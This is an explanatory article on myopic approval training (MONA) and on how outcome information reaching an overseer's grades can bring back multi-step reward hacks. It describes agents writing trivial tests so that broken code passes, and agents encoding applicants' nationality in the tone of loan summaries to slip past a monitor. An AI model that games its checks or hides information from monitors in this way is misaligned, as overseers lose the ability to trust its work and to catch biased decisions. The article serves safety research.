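# Learning from past results versus grading by a trajectory's own results in myopic approval training

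## Myopic training with approval, and two ways results can reach the approver

In myopic approval training, an overseer grades each action an AI agent takes, and training pushes the agent to earn the best grade it can for that action, regardless of any later grade or reward. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a fixed procedure. The purpose is safety, because an agent whose training never credits it with later rewards gains nothing from a scheme that is rewarded only after several moves. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a detailed version, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), and test it in three small environments.

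The protection from myopic training lasts only as long as the grades do not bring in rewards from later in the run. An overseer who waits to see how an action turned out, and grades it accordingly, reintroduces those rewards. But an overseer also has to know how such actions usually turn out, or the grades will be worthless, and that knowledge comes from past results. It is hard to say how far these two uses of results differ.

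### How ordinary reinforcement learning looks ahead

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by letting it act and scoring its actions with numbers called *rewards*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation, or *state*. In modern systems, this rule is a neural network. The agent works in *steps*, each of which ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. A step may be a mouse click or a page of code, depending on how the designers divide the task. An *episode* is one bounded attempt at the task, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in that episode.

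Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole episode. What counts in favour of an action at step *i* is therefore the expected value of

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

and so on to the last step, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how heavily later rewards weigh. Take a chess program that gives up its queen and wins ten moves later. The reward for winning flows back along the game, and training makes the sacrifice more likely next time. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in *MONA*, a blog post with the same short title as the paper, call this "foresight-via-optimization" and attribute most of RL's power to it. Nobody has to tell the agent that the sacrifice is a good idea. Nobody has to understand why it is one, either.

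That becomes a problem when the reward is a poor measure of what the designers want. A *reward hack* is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacks. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user's mistaken belief and the user gives the answer a thumbs-up. In a multi-step hack, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps and needs at least two of those steps together to earn the high total reward.

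They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and a long run can end up in situations that no human has seen or can judge. This argument concerns future, more capable systems, and the experiments do not test it.

### A programming task with a loophole

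One of the three environments shows a simple multi-step hack. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, receives a small Python problem in plain English. In step one it writes ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. In step two it writes the program. A second language model grades the tests. Its instructions are to check whether each test is valid and correct, and they don't mention whether the tests cover the problem. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a penalty for long code.

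The set-up stands in for a situation in which developers cannot fully check an agent's work and rely on the agent for part of the checking. (The researchers also told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. The stock model was already so good at such problems that training would otherwise have had nothing to improve.)

Under ordinary RL, the agent found the loophole. Farquhar and colleagues report that after about 500 training updates, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and writing a program that returned a constant. The *observed reward*, the measured result that training used, was high, but the agent's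 programs did badly on separate, better tests that it never saw.

Hints of this appeared before the collapse. One problem required capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a string. After some 300 to 400 updates, the ordinary agent's tests for it used only single words and an empty string, while the MONA-trained agent's tests at the same stage included whole sentences and single letters.

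The lazy program, which returns a list unchanged, would fail any decent set of tests, and writing trivial tests gains the agent little unless it is then rewarded for passing them. Writing bad tests is worthwhile because reward from step two flows back to step one.

### What MONA changes

MONA cuts that flow. Setting γ to zero in the formula above leaves only the reward for the current step, and training on that basis is *myopic optimisation*. By itself it tends to produce an agent with no reason to do anything useful for later. So MONA adds a second quantity, *approval*: the overseer's grade for the step, which includes an estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

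r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval. The agent can still end up carrying out long plans, because the overseer can approve of a step for what it makes possible later. The foresight comes from the overseer's judgement, though, and a step that prepares a hack earns nothing extra unless the overseer happens to think it a good step.

In the experiment, the grade for the tests carried a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose the grader gives thorough tests 0.95 and trivial ones 0.90, and the agent's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, thorough tests earn 0.095 + 0.7 = 0.795 under ordinary RL and trivial ones earn 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09, so training reinforces writing trivial tests. Under MONA, step one earns only 0.095 for thorough tests and 0.09 for trivial ones, so training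 reinforces writing thorough tests. The grader doesn't suspect a hack in either case. Its slight preference for better tests is enough under MONA because the large reward at step two doesn't count toward step one.

Farquhar and colleagues trained both agents on identical rewards, using the grade for the tests as the approval, and changed only whether reward passed back to earlier steps. For the MONA agent, they cut each recorded episode into single steps before updating the model. Across ten repetitions of each method, the MONA agent averaged a lower observed reward but did better on the separate tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, but only the ordinary agent learned it.

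In an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, Filan (2025) questioned how much of this result was due to MONA. If the grader looked only at correctness, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones, and myopic training would favor neither. Lindner answered that the model's starting habits would then decide which it wrote, with no pressure from training to abandon them. He also said that the grader probably favored more thorough tests despite its instructions, that this was probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial ones, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought the grader was a fair stand-in for a human who cannot judge tests perfectly but finds ten identical ones odd. Because both agents had the same grader, the experiment is good evidence that the backward flow of reward produced the hack, but it is weaker evidence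 about what a myopic agent does when its overseer is indifferent between trivial and thorough tests.

MONA does not rule out single-step hacks. In the same task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and printed the expected answer, without solving the general problem. The penalty for long code discouraged this one-step hack. A MONA agent also has a strong incentive to make its current step *look* good to the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept these limitations because they assume that people can evaluate single actions more easily than long trajectories, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. The designers must therefore keep each step small enough to judge.

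The method also does not guarantee that multi-step hacks never occur. The path to one might happen to look best to the overseer at every step, or a model might pursue one because of goals that this training did not give it. The paper proves that, at any given step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states and rewards. The proof assumes a causal diagram in which nothing that happens later affects the current approval. The rest of the argument about past results depends on whether that assumption holds for a real overseer.

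### Where the idea came from

The approval half of MONA goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no further goal. Christiano hoped that mistakes in setting up such an agent would do less damage than mistakes in specifying a goal for a system to pursue by any means it can find.

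Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, discussed a related distinction between supervising *process* and supervising *outcomes*. In its example, developers could train a business adviser on returns, so that it learns which decisions look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools. Ought preferred foresight, partly because an AI system can learn to game a measure of outcomes. It credited any new ideas in the argument mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, then a researcher at DeepMind.

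In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes describes a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky. The AI system thinks for a while in a sealed environment, without access to the internet or people, and then proposes a next step. Occasionally, an auditor stops the run and judges the proposal before anyone carries it out. The resulting training signal applies only to what the system did since its previous proposal, so training never reinforces a real-world action for its consequences. Byrnes thought this dealt with its target problem of accidentally rewarding small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking, but he doubted that a system trained this way could do much of significance.

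Byrnes later added a note that the idea is now also called MONA. In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, one of the paper's authors agreed that it was the same idea and traced his own version to Christiano and Uesato. The new name is useful because the meaning of "process supervision" has drifted. Lindner told Filan that people now typically use the term to mean rewarding each step, with training still maximising the sum of the rewards. The ordinary agent in the programming task was trained this way, and it learned the hack.

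### Where an overseer's judgement comes from

Farquhar and colleagues require the overseer to base approval on how promising the agent's action looks, without observing its consequences. The overseer can still put enormous effort into this judgment. They mention prediction markets, forecasting exercises, and thousands of hours of human research on a single action.

A team that spends thousands of hours studying a proposed action will surely read about how similar actions went, so the restriction can hardly forbid all knowledge of results. As worded, it concerns the consequences of the action under review and leaves open what an overseer may learn from other runs. A reader proposed something similar in a comment on the blog post, suggesting an approver that could learn over time which of an agent's ideas work. Another commenter replied that an approver trained to solve the task would simply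 learn to accept a stronger agent's advice and would stop constraining it.

Designers of such a system have good reason to want an experienced overseer. In a third environment, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole, Farquhar and colleagues computed near-perfect approvals and then added random noise to them. The myopic agent behaved as intended more consistently when the approvals were accurate. With no approval at all, agents had to optimise over more steps before they could do the task. Outside toy problems, an overseer needs some source of accurate judgement, such as experience. A programmer who objects to ten identical tests, for example, has probably seen a thin set of tests miss a bug.

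Consider two ways in which an overseer of the programming task might use results. (The contrast is an invented illustration and nobody has run it as an experiment.)

One overseer waits to grade the tests until the agent has written its program and she has seen the pass rate. If the agent writes ten trivial tests and its program passes them all, she sees a success and grades the tests highly. The agent still maximises only the grade for its current step, but that grade now includes the reward from step two, so training reinforces trivial tests much as ordinary RL would. She is using *own-outcome information*, which is information about what happened later in the same trajectory as the step she is grading. Lindner, discussing a related case with Filan, described outcome reward "leaking into the approval feedback", and in a loan-review experiment the DeepMind team saw a multi-step hack return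 when approval came from playing the episode forward.

Another overseer has spent a week reading the logs of last month's runs, and grades today's tests as soon as the agent submits them. She is using *past-episode information*, which she learned before grading the current step. Nothing the agent does at step two today can change the grade she gave at step one, which seems to be the separation MONA requires.

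But what she learns depends largely on what was in the logs. If they recorded how last month's programs did on separate, thorough tests, she will have learned that repetitive tests go with broken programs, and she will mark them down. If they recorded only pass rates, she may have learned that short, repetitive tests go with excellent scores. She will then approve of such tests in good faith, and the agent will learn to write them even though each step is trained myopically.

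Filan located the danger in an overseer who can predict that an action will lead to high reward but cannot recognise the trick that produces it. An overseer who cannot predict the reward sees no reason to favour the action, and one who both predicts the reward and recognises the trick will disapprove. Lindner agreed with this description and thought the dangerous case would be uncommon, though he allowed that it could arise with a prediction market. It can also arise when an overseer studies past scores, since she can learn from them that an action works without learning how.

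Last month's runs also came from an earlier version of the same agent. That agent's behavior at step two partly shaped what the overseer learned, which now affects how she grades step one. She grades each run without waiting for its outcome, but over months of training, the results of earlier runs still influence her grades. It is much less obvious that this gives the agent any reason to prepare a hack than it is when the overseer waits for a run's outcome before grading it.

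## What it means for an approval to depend on an outcome

An overseer who waits for the pass rate and one who studied last month's logs both use results to grade. They differ in which results can affect which grades, and through what causal paths. Causal diagrams show these paths, and the safety proof for MONA already relies on such diagrams.

### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes stand for decisions, some for the quantities that training is meant to maximise (utility nodes), and the rest for other relevant factors, such as the state of the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

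Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward when the user clicks. The choice of posts affects the clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to make the user emotional and therefore easier to predict.

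To describe that worry exactly, Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive*. Imagine that the system could choose posts purely for their effect on the user's opinions, while every other effect of its choice stayed as it was. If that would change the expected number of clicks, the system has a control incentive on the user's opinions. In symbols, there is a control incentive on a variable X when, under every optimal policy,

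E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the total utility and both expectations take as given what the agent knows when it decides.

They also prove that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node. In the example, a path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. To remove this incentive, they suggest rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, which come from a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward.

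Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion has limits. A path shows that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and the conclusion is reliable only if the diagram is accurate.

### MONA's theorem and the arrow that breaks it

Farquhar and colleagues apply this criterion to a single action in the middle of an episode. They state in Theorem 3.1 that when a MONA agent takes action a_i at step i, it has a control incentive on the resulting state s_i, the immediate reward r_i and the approval for that step, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the last step, T.

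The proof takes a few lines. Under ordinary RL, every later reward counts in favour of the action, so every reward is a utility node. For any later step j, there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j

and the criterion gives the agent a possible incentive on everything along it. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for step i count in favour of a_i. Both sit one arrow beyond s_i. The action still affects later states and later rewards, but nothing leads from them to either utility node. Without a path, there is no incentive.

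In the programming task, for example, the pass rate has no route into the grade for the tests.

The criterion covers diagrams with a single decision, so the agent's later actions must be modeled as part of the environment, following a given policy. The theorem is also worded as though agents *have* incentives, but the criterion shows only that the diagram *admits* them, meaning that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would produce such an incentive. This doesn't affect the result that matters for safety, which is that a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

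Now let the overseer wait for the pass rate before she grades the tests. That adds one arrow, from the later reward to the approval for step i, and creates the path

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → r_(i+1) → approval for step i

The approval still belongs to step i, but the overseer determines it later, so the arrows form no loop. By the same criterion, the diagram now admits a control incentive on the next state and the next reward. If the overseer waits for the final result of a long episode, the path runs through every state up to the end. This analysis applies the published criterion directly but is not itself a published theorem. It shows that a single arrow is enough to make Theorem 3.1 inapplicable.

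### Changing what happens later in one trajectory

An experiment could show whether that arrow exists for a given overseer. The test below and its companion in the next part use standard notions from causal modelling, but both tests are original to this reference.

An *intervention*, in causal modelling, sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, overrides whatever would normally have determined it, and lets everything downstream respond. Take a step that the overseer has to grade. Hold fixed the history up to that step, the action, and the *overseer snapshot*, the version of the overseer that does the grading. Then intervene on what comes afterwards in the same trajectory: swap a program that passes for one that fails, or a profitable year for a bankruptcy. If some such swap would change the grade, the approval has *trajectory-level dependence*. It has none when

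P(grade | history, action, snapshot, do(later events = y))

is the same for every possible y. Comparing probabilities allows for an overseer whose grades are noisy. Noise does no harm here as long as later events don't influence it.

The later events in the test begin with the agent's next action, so they exclude the immediate result of the action being graded. In Theorem 3.1, the approval is allowed to depend on s_i, the state that the action directly brings about. Rohin Shah, a co-author, wrote in the comments under Farquhar and colleagues' blog post that for an agent operating a computer, he would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. An overseer who sees which page a click opened will catch a click on the wrong link.

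When the overseer is an AI model, the test is easy to run. An experimenter takes a finished episode, replaces everything after the step in question with a different ending, has the same snapshot of the model grade the step in both versions, and compares the grades. An overseer who commits to a grade before the agent's next action and never revises it passes without an experiment, because later events cannot affect the grade.

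There is a matching statistical condition, which developers can check in logs without intervening on anything:

the grade is independent of the realised outcome, given the history, the action and the snapshot.

If approval does not depend on the outcome, steps with the same history, action and overseer snapshot should show the same spread of grades whether they ended well or badly. The comparison must hold the snapshot fixed because, over months of training, the agent may improve while successive overseers grow more generous. Grades pooled across those months would then correlate with outcomes even if no overseer ever saw one. The snapshot must also predate the events that follow the graded step. If developers train the overseer on a trajectory and then ask it to grade that trajectory's early steps, holding the snapshot fixed hides the outcome's influence on the grades.

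The logs can show a correlation between grades and outcomes when the grades don't depend on the outcomes, and they can show none when the grades do. If the overseer knows how hard each programming problem is but the recorded history omits it, hard problems will bring both low grades and low pass rates, so the grades will correlate with outcomes the overseer never saw. If the agent's programs passed in every recorded episode, the logs contain no failures to compare with, so an overseer who would grade the tests lower after a failure will look independent of the outcome. When the logs and the intervention disagree, the intervention is the better guide to whether the grades depend on the outcome.

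### Changing how the agent behaves in every episode

If an overseer studied last month's logs and graded today's tests as they arrived, her approval has no trajectory-level dependence. Detecting the influence of the agent's past behaviour on her judgement requires a different intervention. Everitt and colleagues define a *soft intervention* as a change in the rule by which a variable responds to its causes, rather than in its value on one occasion. Here the rule is the agent's policy at later steps.

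Suppose we change how the agent behaves after step i, but not before or at it, in all the episodes from which the overseer learns. We then retrain the overseer on the new episodes. If it now grades the same history and action differently, the approval has *policy-level dependence*.

In MONA's loan-review task, the agent rewrites a synthetic loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality at the first step. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow gives the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality gives it every time. The multi-step hack is to convey nationality without the monitor detecting it, for example through the tone of the rewritten text.

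Suppose an overseer model has learned from last month's episodes to predict how often each kind of summary leads to a correct decision, and uses that prediction as the grade. Suppose also that the agent's second step responded to tone last month, so that summaries with a telling tone led to correct decisions every time and neutral summaries did so 70% of the time. The overseer would grade them 1.0 and 0.7. If the second step had instead ignored tone and relied on cash flow, both kinds would have led to correct decisions 70% of the time, and both would get 0.7. The grade for a summary with a telling tone therefore depends on how the agent used to behave at a later step. This is policy-level dependence, so the overseer fails the policy-level test. It passes the trajectory-level test because changing today's loan decision would not change today's grade.

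Theorem 3.1 still applies to this agent within an episode. Training credits today's summary only with today's grade, and no path leads from today's decision to that grade. Still, an agent that follows its grades will write the telling summary, because the grade now favours the opening move of the hack. The theorem restricts what the agent has an incentive to *control*, not what the approval rewards. Its diagram also doesn't show where the overseer's judgement came from, since the snapshot enters only as a fixed rule for turning what the overseer sees into a grade. Everitt and colleagues note that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. An overseer who keeps learning creates such a relationship.

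### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues treat outcome dependence as one scale, the extent to which approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves in its environment. They don't separate learning from past results from grading a trajectory by its own results. Assuming perfect optimisation, they expect greater outcome dependence to increase observed reward, possibly through hacks, and to reduce safety. They describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe.

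1. *Predicted outcomes with the overseer's policy.* The overseer predicts how she would complete the task herself from this point and approves of the action if it would help her. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, because she has to be able to carry out the whole plan.
2. *Overseer prediction of action value.* She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent goes on to do. Judging a plan is easier than inventing and executing one, so this leaves the agent more room. Farquhar and colleagues expect it often to be the right choice, and they classify the approvals in their main experiments this way.
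3. *Delegation to a more powerful predictor.* She hands the prediction to a market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that the method is illicit. She would then approve of a hack that she does not understand.
4. *Simulated outcomes with the overseer's policy.* She completes the task herself, in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and derives the approval from the reward she achieves. This excludes hacks that she would almost never complete. It leaves those she might complete unwittingly, and the agent gains by nudging her towards them.
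5. *Simulated outcomes with the AI's policy.* The agent completes the task in a simulator and the overseer grades the consequences. With a perfect simulator the incentives resemble those of ordinary RL. With an imperfect one, the agent at least gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. *Recreating RL.* She lets the whole trajectory play out in reality and computes from the final reward what ordinary RL would have computed.

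In his interview with Filan, Lindner partially defended simulation while discussing a hypothetical agent that makes a mildly intoxicating chemical, which leads its overseer to approve of whatever follows. He argued that an overseer who watches a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving has reason to distrust that approval, whereas one who grades only at the end has already taken the chemical. This defence works if the overseer watches how the result came about, but not if her approval uses only the final score.

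The trajectory-level test also has a gap when the overseer grades by a simulated rollout. A *rollout* is a continuation of an episode from a given state, run to see what results. Changing what later happens in the real trajectory doesn't change the grade. The statistical condition won't detect the problem either, because the simulated and real results can be independent draws from the same starting point. But the rollout starts from the state that the action produced, so the action still affects the grade through the simulated events. The agent can exploit this effect, as it did when the DeepMind team had a frozen model finish the loan task. The trajectory-level test should therefore count any continuation run from the graded step as part of that step's trajectory.

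With that amendment, the two tests classify the constructions as follows. The classifications are inferred from the published descriptions, and the last row is not in the published list.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Trajectory-level dependence | Policy-level dependence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts her own completion of the task | No | No |
| Predicts the action's value | No | Only if she learned from the agent's episodes |
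| Delegates to a stronger predictor | No | Likely, if the predictor learned the agent's habits |
| Completes the task herself and uses the result | Yes | No |
| Has the agent complete it in a simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Recreates RL from the real trajectory | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains on the results of earlier episodes, then grades in advance | No | Yes, if those results reflect the agent's later behaviour |

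Neither kind of dependence implies the other. When the overseer completes the task herself, the grade depends on what follows the action but not on the agent's own later habits. When the overseer has instead been retrained on earlier episodes, the grade depends on those habits but not on what follows the action being graded. It is not obvious where both cases would fit on a single scale of outcome dependence.

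None of the six published constructions is an overseer who retrains on earlier results. The list describes how the overseer grades a step, but not how she learned to grade well. Her place on the scale depends on what she learned, which the list does not record. A retrained overseer would seem to belong near the safe end, because she predicts the action's value. But if she had learned the agent's action values exactly, her grades would favour the same actions as ordinary RL, which is at the other end.

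Both tests can miss a grade that rewards a hack. Filan described an agent that sets up a second optimiser, such as a company or a computer program, and gives it a target. The overseer checks that the target is the right one and approves, without foreseeing the ugly way the second optimiser will reach it. In Lindner's view, such an overseer applies the outcome reward before the outcome occurs. She can do this without later events or past episodes, so the grade can pass both tests.

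Farquhar and colleagues left it to future work to map the range of ways to construct approval in a realistic setting. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins this work in the box-pushing grid and adds several forms of learned approval, which the original list lacked.

### What the authors rule out

The paper says that approval should not depend on "direct observations of the consequences of the agent's action", and that the main thing to avoid is dependence on the actual outcome of an agent acting in the world. Read literally, this only prohibits the approval given to a trajectory from depending on that trajectory's own results.

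The blog post forbids the overseer to check what actually happens, and it also excludes "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes". A reward for a single step can be reverse-engineered from outcomes long before that step occurs. The paper's discussion of related work also advises against using outcome information to construct step-level rewards.

The prohibition extends to the method in *MATH-SHEPHERD* (2023), which the paper cites as ruled out. Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to train a model to score each step of a maths solution without paying people to label the steps. They had a separate language model, the "completer", finish each partial solution eight times. For training, they labelled a step as good if at least one of the eight attempts reached the known correct answer. (An alternative rule uses the share of attempts that succeed.) They then trained a scorer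 on these labels and used it to reward new steps.

The scorer can reward a new step without information about how that attempt ends, so there is no trajectory-level dependence. There is also no policy-level dependence, unless developers use the agent itself as the completer, because a change in the later behaviour of the agent being trained would not alter labels produced with a separate model. Farquhar and colleagues still exclude the method. Their objection must therefore extend to outcome information from another model's attempts, which neither test covers.

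The MONA paper does not apply such a broad rule consistently. In the box-pushing grid, it computes approvals from the expected future rewards of a policy that already behaves as intended. It also describes the redesigned post-recommender of Everitt and colleagues as a special case of MONA with the environment's reward removed. The reward in that design is a prediction of clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest several ways to obtain it, including training a model to predict the clicks each post would receive if the system offered it individually. An approver of that kind would normally learn from recorded clicks, which are past outcomes.

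However, Everitt and colleagues' design requires the model to predict what the *original* user would click, without absorbing the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. Clicks recorded in ordinary sessions would reflect that effect, and a model trained on them could learn to favour posts that get clicks only from a user whom the system has already stirred up. The requirement therefore lets the model learn from past results but restricts which ones it may use. Neither the paper's ban on direct observation nor the post's ban on reverse-engineered rewards includes this restriction.

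## Approval that uses the results of the trajectory being graded

An overseer most clearly breaks MONA's rule when she waits for a run to end and then grades each step by the reward that followed it. Farquhar and colleagues call this "recreating RL" and state, without a derivation, that it makes MONA equivalent to ordinary RL. The derivation is short and standard, and it also shows how little of the later reward the grades have to include before training favors a hack.

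### Why the two updates are the same

The language models in the MONA experiments learned by *policy gradient*. After an episode, an algorithm of this kind goes through the actions the agent took and makes each one more or less likely, in proportion to a score. The change to the network's parameters θ that comes from step i is

α · (score for step i) · ∇ log π(a_i | s_i)

Here α is a small constant and π(a_i | s_i) is the probability that the policy takes action a_i in state s_i. The last factor is the direction in which to move θ to make that action more likely.

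In ordinary RL, the score is everything the agent collects from step i onwards:

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

MONA cuts the episode into single steps before the update, so the score is only

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

Now suppose the overseer waits for the episode to end and sets her approval equal to the later rewards, discounted in the usual way:

r_A(i) = γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

The immediate reward r_I(i) is just r(i), so MONA's score has become the score of ordinary RL. Nothing else in the update differed to begin with, because cutting up a finished episode doesn't change which states the agent visited or what it did there. The two methods therefore make the same change to θ after every single episode. (Most implementations subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual score, to reduce noise. The updates match exactly if both methods subtract the same baseline, and they match on average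 if the baselines differ but depend only on the state.)

With the invented grades from the programming task, trivial tests would again out-earn thorough ones at step one, by 1.09 to 0.795.

Few overseers would copy out the final score. It is easier to imagine one who judges the tests mostly on their merits and lets the pass rate nudge her grade. Say she starts from 0.095 for thorough tests and 0.09 for trivial ones, and adds w times the pass rate (70% and 100%). Trivial tests then win when

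0.09 + 1.0·w > 0.095 + 0.7·w

which happens as soon as w exceeds 1/60, or just under 2%. In a two-step task, w does the same job as γ, so this overseer has in effect turned the discount factor up from zero to w. The threshold is so low because the grader barely preferred thorough tests. Had she preferred them by 0.1 instead of 0.005, the hack would not have paid until w reached a third. An overseer with strong and correct opinions about a step can afford some contamination by its outcome, but an overseer who can hardly tell a good step from a bad one can afford almost none, and MONA is meant for overseers of the second sort.

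### The loan experiment

The loan-review task gives a cleaner measurement of a hack than the programming task because of how Farquhar and colleagues built the data. They drew each applicant's age, income, gender, education and occupation at random and set the expenses close to the income. They labelled an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, cash flow predicts the final label with 70% accuracy, while nationality predicts it perfectly.

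The agent, again a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, earns +1 when the decision it bases on its own summary alone matches the label, and −1 when it doesn't. An agent that always goes by cash flow averages

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

and no agent without access to nationality can do better. An average well above 0.4 means that nationality has got through the summary. In this made-up world, 0.4 is the result the designers want, since it is the fairer one.

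A second copy of the model, frozen so that training no longer changes it, monitors the summaries. It rates each one from 0 to 10 on how much it discusses or alludes to nationality. The reward for step one is that rating times −0.1, and this penalty serves as the approval. As in the programming task, the two agents differ only in whether the later reward is also credited to step one.

Both agents received average monitor penalties below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The MONA agent's decisions earned roughly 0.4, and the ordinary agent's earned more. To test whether nationality caused this difference, the team changed only the nationality in the same applications, keeping the labels the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. This pattern held in all five repetitions of each method.

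The ordinary agent had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its prose. In one case, a teacher earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and wants to borrow $5,000. The summary reports a "very low debt-to-income ratio" if the applicant is Welsh, but warns of "very little disposable income" and a margin that needs careful consideration if the applicant is English. When an English applicant's finances looked good, the agent sometimes emphasised information missing from the form, such as a credit history. None of this alludes to nationality, so the monitor had nothing to penalise.

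In one run, the team accidentally flipped the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries without mentioning it. The team's explanation is that the stock model already tended not to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried during training. So the experiment is weak evidence that monitoring teaches an agent to hide things, though it is still good evidence that the reward for the decision taught it to encode nationality. The experiment also suggests that the overseer's discernment had little to do with the MONA agent's behavior. The overseer's approval was close to zero for nearly every summary, so the agent probably wrote neutral ones because nothing rewarded it for writing any other kind.

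### A frozen model finishes the episode

The monitor's approval is safe but carries almost no information about which summaries are useful. An obvious improvement is to test each summary. To do this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a frozen model, let that model make the loan decision, and used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained myopically, and its own decision at step two did not affect the grade for step one.

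The hack quickly returned, with the agent learning to write warm summaries for Welsh applicants and cool ones for English applicants. The frozen model read these summaries and accepted or rejected applicants accordingly. Swapping the applicants' nationalities changed its decisions.

For example, suppose the frozen model judges neutral summaries by cash flow and is right 70% of the time, so the approval averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it is right 90% of the time when the summaries have a telling tone, the approval averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An agent that optimizes only its grade for the summary will learn the telling tone because it doubles that grade, even if the agent has no plan for step two. The frozen model doesn't have to recognize the tone as a signal, only react to a gloomy summary as most readers would.

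Farquhar and colleagues explain that the frozen model removes the agent's incentive to coordinate with its later self, but that the agent still has an incentive to coordinate with the frozen model.

This raises a doubt about the original result. If a stock model responds to tone without any training, perhaps the ordinary agent's hack was never a two-step scheme. Perhaps the summary did all the work. The team checked by handing each agent's summaries, at many points in training, to a frozen decision-maker and comparing rewards. Their measure, the *learned decision advantage*, is

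(agent's own reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's own reward

The MONA agent's summaries were neutral, but it had learned to make good decisions from them, and a model without that training did about 50% worse. For the ordinary agent, this drop started small and grew to a similar size by the end of training. The ordinary agent seems to have first found a simple trick that works on any reader that responds to tone, and later developed a code that its own second step could read better than an outside model could.

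A frozen model cannot learn a code, so only the simpler trick can have earned its approval. The paper is slightly inconsistent about what to call this trick. It reports that multi-step reward hacking re-emerged under the rollout approval, but soon after it describes the same kind of behaviour, early in ordinary training, as a "single-step" hack, in quotation marks. Its appendix calls that behaviour "coordination-free". The trick can be called multi-step because the summary gains nothing unless a later step acts on its tone, and single-step because the agent had to learn only one of the two moves.

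The distinction matters less than it might seem, because myopic training can supply the other move by itself. The agent's second step earns its own reward for correct decisions. Once the summaries carry nationality in their tone, reading the tone raises that reward, and myopic training reinforces it. Approval from the rollout teaches the first half of the hack and the ordinary step-two reward teaches the second, without any reward flowing backward between them. (This is an inference from the set-up, which the paper does not test separately.)

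### What the rollout result rules out

A rule that only forbade the overseer to look at what the agent did next would have allowed this approval, and the agent would still have learned the hack. To keep the incentive out, the rule has to exclude both the trajectory's own outcome and the measured results of any other continuation from the graded step, as the amended trajectory-level test does. Farquhar and colleagues argue more broadly that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real-world consequences. Their experiment directly supports the narrower rule. It does not bear on grades based on episodes that finished before the action, because the agent's tone cannot change how those episodes turned out.

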